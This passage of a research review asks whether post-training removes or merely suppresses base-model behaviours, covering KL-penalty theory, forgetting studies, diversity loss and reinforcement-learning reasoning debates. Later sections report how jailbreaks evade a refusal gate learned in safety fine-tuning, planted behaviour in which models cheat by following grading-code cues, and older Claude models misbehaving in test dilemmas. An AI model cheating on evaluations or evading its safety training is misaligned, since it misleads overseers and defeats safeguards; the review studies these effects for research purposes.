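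Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model itself, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a substitute. When they gave the chat model text from the substitute, the chat model's predictions converged on the substitute's. The theory's estimate of how much text would change the chat model's behavior, three sentences, was close to the length that did. However, language models readily imitate the text they are given, so the chat model might have picked up the behavior from the prompt instead of returning to a component it already had.

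Wolf and colleagues also estimated b for a pretrained model without alignment training and found it was about a fifth of the chat model's. If training had only reweighted fixed components, it would have changed α but not b. The chat model's larger b suggests that post-training altered the components themselves, which is closer to reshaping. A larger b would also make the suppressed behavior easier to trigger than its low starting probability implies. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and the estimates depend on how well the substitutes represent the real components.

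### How real training departs from the ideal

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty in RLHF often keeps the model close to the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than the base model. SFT itself usually has no such penalty. Korbak and colleagues note that it amounts to minimizing a divergence between the training examples and the model. With unlimited training and capacity, the model would match the distribution of the example dialogues, whatever the base model was like. Much of the base model may remain because SFT is short, but the objective doesn't guarantee that.

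The reference can also move during training. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that penalizes divergence from the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, with no separate reference model. If developers repeatedly train to the optimum and then make the result the new reference, each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r(y)/β). This means m rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty coefficient of β/m, a relationship *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also uses. In the worked example, three rounds would increase the disadvantage from 7β to 21β, and the behavior would need 16 favorable sentences instead of seven.

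Some developers drop the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it. In one, the developers argued that a large departure from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning. Dymetman points out that plain reward maximization has no unique solution when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong. A model that repeats a single correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. Which base-model behaviors survive then depends on the details of training and can't be predicted from the objective.

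A very weak KL penalty (a small coefficient β) does little to guarantee that the starting model's behavior survives. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the optimal model can be written as a mixture that includes an intact copy of the starting model with a weight of at least exp(−1/β). For β = 0.1, that minimum is about 0.000045, a low weight that a few sentences of context might overcome. For β = 0.001, it is exp(−1000), which is too small to matter in practice.

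Real networks also only approximate the optimum. Dymetman uses a model small enough to calculate exactly to show how poor the approximation can be. The model generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The ideal solution would keep the starting model's relative odds among those nine. But the trainable model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent the required link between the first and last. With β at 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. With β at 0.1, it put 97 percent on just one sequence. Models of the same form could have come much closer to the ideal. In another test, a model that could represent the ideal solution also collapsed when the penalty was weak.

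The direction of the KL penalty contributes to this. The penalty averages over the trained model's own text, so it only lightly penalizes the model for losing text that the reference model would have produced. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions while training language models and found that the models could settle on a narrow set of solutions with little divergence in the penalized direction, while divergence in the other direction grew much larger. Losing text in this way could explain why some reverted text has an unusually narrow range of subjects, such as Claude's mapmakers.

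The approximation is also likely to be worst for rare behavior. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that learning which response is best is much easier than learning the optimum's full set of probabilities. A behavior with odds of 1.9 in 100,000 would appear about twice in 100,000 training samples, which would provide very little information for keeping its probability at the ideal value. Updates aimed at common responses could also push that probability up or down by accident.

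Even a perfect match with the formula would not show how the network produces the distribution. Korbak and colleagues note that developers can approximate the same target either by changing a model's weights or by filtering the outputs of an unmodified model. For example, a program could draw responses from the base model and accept each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted responses would follow q* exactly, and the base model would be unchanged. A developer could then train a new network from scratch on those responses until it produced the same distribution. The new network would respond to every context as the filtered system does, including contexts that bring back base-like text, without containing any of the base model's weights.

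## What base and post-trained models do differently

Real post-training departs from the ideal, so researchers also have to measure its effects. The most direct way is to run a base model and its post-trained version on the same tasks. Outsiders can do this with open models such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo, whose developers release both sets of weights.

### Answers lost and gained

A model can forget some facts and learn others without changing its average test score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question on 12 public benchmarks. They counted answers that went from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer.

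Instruction tuning, the post-training that makes a base model a general assistant, changed many of Llama 3.1 8B's answers but barely changed its average score. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 54.5 to 55.1 percent, while 10.8 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 11.4 percent went from wrong to right.

The correction is needed because the tests are multiple choice. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If its accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, lucky guesses account for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions at the start. Multiplying that share by the later error rate gives an estimate of how many answers would flip by chance:

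chance flips = (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

They subtract this from both counts. With four options and 70 percent accuracy both times, the correction removes 3 percentage points.

That is probably too little. A model that guessed on a question before training, and still doesn't know the answer, will guess again and be wrong three times in four. In the example, luck alone would then turn 7.5 percent of answers from right to wrong. The problem may be smaller in practice, at least for strong models. The last round of reinforcement learning seems to have left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, almost unchanged, and it showed only 1.3 percent forgetting.

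| Training stage | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code, from a base model | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Instruction tuning, from a general base model | 6.7–10.8 | 8.2–11.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a base model (one outlier left out) | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training on little data, from an instruction-tuned model | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training on much data, from an instruction-tuned model | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

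The second and third rows are the most relevant because they compare base models with finished assistants. In both, the assistants still got right most of what the base models had got right, and the gains usually outweighed the losses. The gains were largest in maths, and the losses were largest in the categories that Harmon and colleagues label knowledge and culture. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 percent of its answers on culture, but that label is too broad for a category that consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films.

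Some of these losses clearly reflect how the models responded to the prompt rather than lost knowledge. The outlier, a maths model with 21.4 percent forgetting, often ignored the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models further pretrained on code seemed to forget a great deal with a chat prompt, largely because they buried their answers in code. The apparent forgetting shrank when the prompt included worked examples. Harmon and colleagues point out that a right answer may turn wrong only because the prompt no longer brings out knowledge the model still has.

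### Changes in default behavior

Multiple-choice accuracy measures only a small part of what an assistant does. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. They trained seven models on legal or medical data and measured the change in each. All seven were already instruction-tuned, so the results show how additional post-training affects an assistant and are only indirect evidence of how the first round affects a base model.

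After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on a standard knowledge test, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4 percent. Default behavior generally changed more than knowledge did. After SFT on the legal data, Gemma models scored 11.3 percent lower on knowledge and skills, while their answers became 39.3 percent less verbose and their willingness to attempt underspecified requests fell by 54.9 percent.

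Under matched conditions, SFT lowered average scores by 12.66 percent, while DPO lowered them by 2.71 percent. When DPO followed SFT, it reversed some of the losses. Llama models' instruction-following scores fell by 13.5 percent after SFT, then recovered to within 1.7 percent of their original level after DPO.

This recovery suggests SFT had hidden the skill and DPO uncovered it. But the DPO data contained 126,000 examples, about twice as many as the SFT data, so DPO may have partly retaught the skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much DPO a model without the skill would need to learn it.

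### Fit to human behavior

A base model learns from text that people wrote, so it should be fairly good at predicting what people will do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether post-training preserves this ability. They assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word.

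The study gave each transcript to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to the participant's actual keypress or choice. This is a good test of suppression because it measures the model's probabilities directly and doesn't depend on whether the model role-plays a human.

Base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three averages are below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

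The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the newer assistants got worse.

The difference appeared in every domain and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human reasoning biases and that post-training replaces these with correct answers.

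Binz and colleagues found that models' top answers match people's less often after post-training. Greater decisiveness can't fully explain this, because putting nearly all the probability on one answer where people vary wouldn't change how often the top answer matches theirs. The finding is still consistent with suppression, since reweighting by reward can change which answer is most likely and, in the ideal case, leaves the original odds recoverable.

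By the middle of a session, the transcript included many of the participant's earlier responses. If the right context were enough to restore human-like prediction, these responses should have helped, but the average gap remained. It would be useful to know whether the gap narrows as a session goes on. Adding the participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

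Further training does not have to cause this loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better on experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28. The loss seems to come from what companies train their assistants to do.

### Lost variety and how much of it returns

Assistants also write less varied text than base models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a man named Liam behind.

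They trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the one that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Suppose this preference for typical text adds α log p₀(y) to the reward. The ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then becomes

q*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

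where r is the rest of the reward. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and a joke that was four times as likely as another equally good one becomes 16 times as likely. If α is 4β, it becomes 1,024 times as likely. The rare joke almost disappears, but the order of the jokes stays the same, and anyone who knew γ could reverse the change.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the loss of variety persisted even at high sampling temperatures, which flatten a model's probabilities, and that the markers in the chat template themselves narrowed the output. If post-training only sharpened the base model's distribution uniformly, a higher temperature should restore much of the variety. The findings don't refute the formula, because temperature works on one token at a time and γ on whole responses. But they suggest that post-training does something besides uniform sharpening, and that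 the template partly controls whether the narrowing appears.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five, each with its probability. They tested the method on poems with Tulu 3, an assistant built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, and scored variety by how much the poems differed in meaning.

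The base model's poems scored 45.4 percent for diversity. When asked directly for a poem, the assistant scored 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 percent, about two thirds of the base model's score. So the assistant could still produce much more varied poems than it did by default.

A variety score can't show whether these poems match the base model's, because two equally varied collections can have no kind of poem in common. The best evidence that verbalized sampling recovers the original distribution comes from simpler questions. Asked to name US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave numbers close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Over 40 such questions, answers from verbalized sampling also matched RedPajama better than answers to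 direct requests did.

This is suggestive, but RedPajama only approximates the training data, and how often a state appears in text isn't the same as how often a base model would name it when asked. A post-trained model could also have learned that people mention California more than Wyoming and report that as a fact, without recovering any base-model behavior.

Another, simpler explanation for the variety is that a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' human ratings partly support this explanation. On a four-point scale of variety, jokes scored 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 in a plain list and 3.01 in a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more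 difference for poems, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39.

So far, verbalized sampling is good evidence that post-training suppressed the model's ability to vary its output without removing it, but only weak evidence that the base distribution survived. Because the weights of Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 are public, researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by sampling poems from the Llama base model and from Tulu 3 with verbalized sampling, then computing the probability each model assigns to the other's poems.

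### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

Many researchers believed that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, challenged this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

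pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. The average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 2 percent to 45 percent with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99.4 percent to 50 percent with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

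Lucky guesses could produce a result like this, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On one school maths test, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23, so guessing can't explain much of the base model's success there.

Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems for which the model produced no correct answers at all. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, recovered only a little of the difference. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't keep the base model's solutions available either, and it gave much lower pass@128 than training without any penalty.

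Yue and colleagues allow that post-training can add abilities. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised the model's pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that the training runs in such experiments are too short. They report that with longer reinforcement learning, models find strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and performance sometimes began to decline.

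Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the curves fall but dispute what this means. They note that training usually samples only about eight attempts per problem. If just one is correct, the estimated success rate p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it does narrow the set of solutions the model uses, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

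In one experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

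So a falling total doesn't prove that nothing new appeared. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a base model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 almost half the time. When every attempt is wrong, training has no correct answer to reinforce and can only move probability away from wrong answers, onto solutions the model might already have produced very rarely.

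*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a broad family of these methods can't make progress if the base model never gives a correct answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests getting around this limit by improving the small steps a model can already do until it can chain them together. If a problem takes ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the model solves it about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as showing that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but leaves open whether they can learn entirely new ones.

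Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final output distribution but not the internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that seem to emerge during training, though most of the useful features already existed in the base model.

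Reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly made existing solutions more likely, though it also added a few new ones. Yue and colleagues used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, at a time when developers used much less computing for this stage, so their curves are poor evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to the strongest models now.

### How far trained changes spread

If post-training changes behavior only in situations like those in its training data, the base model's behavior should still appear in other situations. Anthropic's researchers have reported both narrow and broad effects of post-training.

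*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) examines older Claude models that misbehaved in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases resembling the test improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits. Other kinds of training generalized much better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on the test almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

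Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic about alignment training in general in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The narrow cases are more informative about suppression. If a model passes the test it was trained on but does no better in an audit, whatever produced the bad behavior is evidently still there, and the context determines whether it appears. The broad cases are harder to interpret, because when misbehavior is near zero, training could have removed its source or suppressed it across a wider range of situations.

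Neither result shows that the misbehavior came from the base model, because it could have come from an earlier stage of post-training. Good behavior doesn't necessarily come from post-training either, since some base models refuse harmful requests before anyone trains them to.

### Missing behavior can be hidden or gone

A behavior that never appears in testing may still have a probability well above zero. If n independent samples contain no example of it, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, or about 1.2 percent for 256 samples. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million samples, and the limit would apply only to the prompts used. A different prompt can sometimes restore a skill that fine-tuning seemed to have erased.

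More samples and better prompts would not settle whether post-training removed a behavior, because removal depends on how much training it takes to bring the behavior back. Two assistants could answer every tested prompt the same way, even if one could relearn the old behavior from ten examples and the other needed as many as a model that never had it.

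## Experiments on small models whose abilities are known

When a commercial assistant doesn't show a behavior, outsiders usually can't be sure its base model ever had it. Some researchers therefore build small models with an ability they choose in advance, fine-tune them on something else, and then look for the original ability inside the network. They can also train the control model that the definition of removal requires, one that never had the ability.

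### A counter that adds one

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built two kinds of model. For the first, they wrote a short program that counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, then used a tool called Tracr to translate it directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because they had written the ability into the weights, they knew how the network carried it out.

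For the second kind, they trained a network of about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly replacing symbols with randomly chosen replacements. Each string came with a marker for one of five tasks, such as counting how often a given letter appears in the last 40 positions.

They then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some runs, they made every string in the fine-tuning data for the grammar-trained models contain exactly one more b than a. A string with six a's then has seven b's, so the model can get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. On an ordinary string with six a's and two b's, this shortcut gives seven instead of two.

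Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If the old ability computes f(x) from a string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), and g is the wrapper. Here f counts the a's in x, and g(n) = n + 1. They call an old ability strongly relevant to the new task if a wrapper around it solves the task in general, and weakly relevant if the wrapper works only on the fine-tuning data.

The test scores are consistent with the model using the shortcut. One grammar-trained model had almost never counted b's in pretraining. After fine-tuning on rigged strings, it counted the b's correctly in 100 percent of rigged test strings and in none of the ordinary ones. Its accuracy at counting a's in ordinary strings fell from 100 to 17.5 percent. From its answers alone, it seemed to have lost most of its original ability.

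### Finding the old count inside the network

For their first internal test, Jain and colleagues estimated which neurons most hurt performance on the old task and deleted them, a method called pruning. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and lowered its accuracy on b's. In a Tracr model fine-tuned on rigged strings, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60 percent.

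Pruning could hardly have retaught the network to count, even though choosing the neurons required correct answers to the old task. Specifying 15 neurons takes less than 200 bits, even with 10,000 to choose from, which is a very short program in the terms Vergara-Browne and colleagues use. The counting must therefore have survived fine-tuning.

In the second test, Jain and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear readout, on the output of each layer and found that it could usually recover the number of a's. This is weaker evidence, because a model that finds the number of b's by adding one to the number of a's still has to count the a's. They also trained models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, which works directly against the old behavior. The probes could usually still recover the correct count.

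Finally, they retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. If the old ability was strongly relevant to counting b's, it returned within 100 to 1,000 iterations. If it was weakly relevant, it took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b's but not a's took 4,500, and learned to count a's only with the larger of the two learning rates tested.

By the definition of removal, the ability survived in both cases. In the second, however, relearning saved only a third of the training the control needed, even though models with weakly relevant abilities were the ones that recovered after a few deletions. Ordinary retraining evidently doesn't always restore an ability in the quickest way, so more of the ability can remain than slow relearning suggests. The control was also a demanding comparison because it could already count another letter.

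### Stories without twists

Counting letters is far from what language models usually do, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 91-million-parameter models that wrote children's stories. The training data, TinyStories, labels each story with features such as dialogue or a twist. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method left out all stories with twists. A harsher one also added the "twist" label to stories without twists, so that the model learned to ignore the label.

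The researchers then trained the models on twist stories again, and gave the same training to a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They used a classifier to measure how many of the generated stories had a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 iterations | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories left out, larger learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
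| Label also made misleading, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Label also made misleading, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models in the second and third rows are the fairest to compare with the control, because they started at the same rate. They relearned faster at first, but the control had caught up by 3,000 iterations. The percentages are also rough. All but one match counts out of 16, which suggests very small samples, and a difference of nine stories to five would not be reliable.

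The models' prediction error on twist stories is better evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 iterations in the fine-tuned models, and the control's error never got as low. So the fine-tuned models kept something useful for modelling twists that the control didn't acquire during retraining.

### When fine-tuning altered the ability

The abilities did not survive every kind of fine-tuning. Whether they survived depended heavily on the learning rate and on how much training the model already had on the new task. The next table gives the accuracy of grammar-trained models at counting a's after 10,000 iterations of training to count b's, with no rigged strings. All of them started at about 100 percent.

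| Learning rate in fine-tuning | b's were 0.1% of pretraining counts | b's were 30% of pretraining counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.00001 | 10.2% | 97.5% |
| 0.000001 | 29.0% | 99.9% |

Models in the right-hand column could already count b's, so they had little to learn from fine-tuning, and the two lower rates barely changed their old behavior. A base model trained on many chatbot transcripts may be in a similar position when post-training begins. In the left-hand column, the lowest rate preserved more of the old behavior, but the models learned the new task poorly, reaching only 51.8 percent accuracy on b's.

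These scores measure behavior, so a low one could still mean suppression. The Tracr models show damage more clearly. Even very gentle retraining restored the counting of a's after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but retraining failed to restore it after fine-tuning at 0.1. Rigged data was again the exception. The network kept attending to the a's even at the highest rate, presumably because the shortcut depended on them. Jain and colleagues note that Tracr's sparse weights make training unstable, so a network that learned to count through training might be harder to damage.

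In these experiments, an old ability was least likely to be lost when the new task used it. This suggests that a base model's grammar and factual knowledge probably survive post-training, since an assistant needs them all the time. It is weaker evidence about what happens to the habit of continuing a user's message, which an assistant is supposed to avoid.

### Inferring the wrong task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha and colleagues proposed that a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks it trains. This would explain why a model stops showing an ability it still has. A user can then restore an older skill by making the prompt less like the fine-tuning data, a technique they call conjugate prompting.

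The idea is easier to see if the model's answer depends on a hidden task θ:

P(y|x) = Σ P(θ|x) · P(y|x, θ)

A model's score on a task depends on how often it recognizes the task and how well it then performs it. Suppose a model recognizes a task 90 percent of the time and, when it does, succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an overall score of 72 percent. If fine-tuning cuts recognition to 10 percent but leaves the skill unchanged, the score drops to 8 percent. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable would raise it to 80 percent.

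In their 2023 experiments, Jain and colleagues gave the counting task three interchangeable markers in pretraining, then used only one of them when fine-tuning the model to count b's. The model could no longer count a's with that marker, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough practice at counting b's. Probes recovered the number of a's from the middle layers whichever marker was used. The ability was thus intact, and the marker determined whether the model used it.

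Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the same division in larger models. They fine-tuned four finished assistants, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on a sequence of new tasks. They represented each task by a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of the ten attention heads that contributed most to performing it. This vector stands in for θ.

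On Hellaswag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, putting the original function vector back into a fine-tuned model raised its score by 7.3 points on average. In one case, subtracting the vector for the newly trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

Those gains partly reflect the choice to report the best result from the five layers tried. Most of the experiments also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA makes overshadowing more likely than full post-training does.

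One of their results fits the theory poorly. Under the theory, worked examples in the prompt should reduce forgetting because they make the task easier to infer. But after Llama 2 7B was trained on a series of classification tasks, its Hellaswag score fell by about 35 points with five examples in the prompt and by only about 10 without them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the way the model infers a task from examples. If so, fine-tuning had damaged one of a base model's most useful skills, the ability to learn from context.

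### A gate for unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, describe what a gate for refusals looks like in the weights, which implicit inference leaves unspecified. They again used strings from a grammar, but each input now combined an operation with something to perform it on, imitating requests such as "design a bike" and "design a bomb". Neither part was unsafe by itself. Safety fine-tuning taught the model to output a special "null" token, representing a refusal, for unsafe combinations.

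Let W be one layer's weight matrix before safety training and ΔW the change that training makes. An internal signal a then produces

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

In the simplest case, ΔW has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, and the added term is u multiplied by the dot product v·a. The vector v detects a feature of the input, and u marks the output when that feature is present. If v·a is 0 for the bike and 3 for the bomb, the layer's output for the bike is unchanged, and its output for the bomb has 3u added to it. Both outputs still include the old output Wa.

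Jain and colleagues measured changes close to this description. ΔW had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its outputs also lay mostly in the null space of Wᵀ, the directions in which the original layer produced almost nothing, so the flag was easy for later layers to separate from ordinary signals. Scaling ΔW beyond its trained size made weakly trained models harder to jailbreak (to trick into unsafe answers) without reducing their performance on safe inputs.

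Successful jailbreaks got past the detector, and ΔW affected the internal signals about as little for them as for safe inputs. The strongest attack worked 97.2 percent of the time on one model trained with DPO. One type of attack used an operation marker that had the same meaning as one in the safety training data but did not appear in that data itself. The researchers compare this to asking in a language that the safety data didn't cover, which also moves a prompt away from the fine-tuning distribution.

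This is the most detailed account of a suppressing gate in these experiments, but it covers only part of post-training. When the team continued ordinary instruction training instead, the weight change was much less confined to the null space. That training overlapped more with what the layer already did, so it could have reshaped more of it. The team found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so the differences include the effects of all post-training.

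### Training away planted objectives

Other researchers plant a bad behavior in a model and then try to train it away. In one preliminary study from 2026, researchers taught models with 3 to 20 billion parameters to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue to the wrong answer, such as a line of grading code or a claim about what an expert believes. The models cheated almost every time. The researchers then ranked five training methods in a "suppression hierarchy".

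SFT on correct answers reduced cheating by 83 percent on average. Reinforcement learning reduced it by an average of 13 percent, though individual runs ranged from 0 to 98 percent. DPO reduced it by an average of 1 percent in eight of nine conditions and by 68 percent in the ninth. Training the model on its own corrected outputs reduced it by an average of 16 percent.

The reinforcement learning methods fail because they compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above average. If the model cheats in every answer, all the scores are equal and nothing changes. DPO fails because it trains the model to increase the ratio of the good answer's probability to the bad answer's, relative to where it started. If the good answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, that ratio grows by a factor of about a million, but the model still cheats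 almost every time.

For SFT, the study went further and described the result as erasure for two reasons. After SFT, the models followed the cues about as often as models that had never learned to cheat, and further training on harmless data didn't bring the cheating back. On average, more SFT reduced the cheating rate from 47 to 33 percent, while DPO raised it only to 52 percent.

But the harmless data contained no cheating and often rewarded correct answers. In models where DPO had failed to remove the cheating, the same additional SFT reduced it from 89 to 36 percent. Because this SFT itself trained the models away from cheating, it could not measure how much of the old behavior remained. Testing for removal would require retraining the models on cheating examples.

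He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, retrained suppressed models on the data that had originally taught them to misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked well at first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the rate at which a cue turned a right answer into the planted wrong one from 70.3 to 5.9 percent. But they report that SFT often leaves the behavior shallowly suppressed and easy to reactivate. The exception was a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in which SFT on the cued questions withstood a large amount of retraining better than the alternatives did.

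Their scores also undermine the argument from similar cheating rates. Before anyone planted the behavior, GPT-OSS-20B followed the cues 26.1 percent of the time. SFT lowered the rate far below that, so it must have taught the model to resist cues in general. A model that has learned to resist cues can match an untouched model's cheating rate without having lost anything.

The ranking of methods didn't replicate either. In He and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reduced cheating to 6.6 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, where the earlier study had found practically no effect, but it still failed in Qwen3-4B. Their version of GPT-OSS-20B didn't cheat every time, which probably gave training some honest answers to reinforce. If so, the ranking depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers had instilled the cheating.

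### From small models to assistants

Jain and colleagues' 2023 experiments deliberately used learning rates for fine-tuning that were well below those of pretraining, as developers commonly do. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a research note on LessWrong, suggests that the learning rate can determine the outcome in much larger models too. In one experiment, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model followed an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers then trained the model only with the flag set to 0 and tested whether it would still mention cats when the flag was 1.

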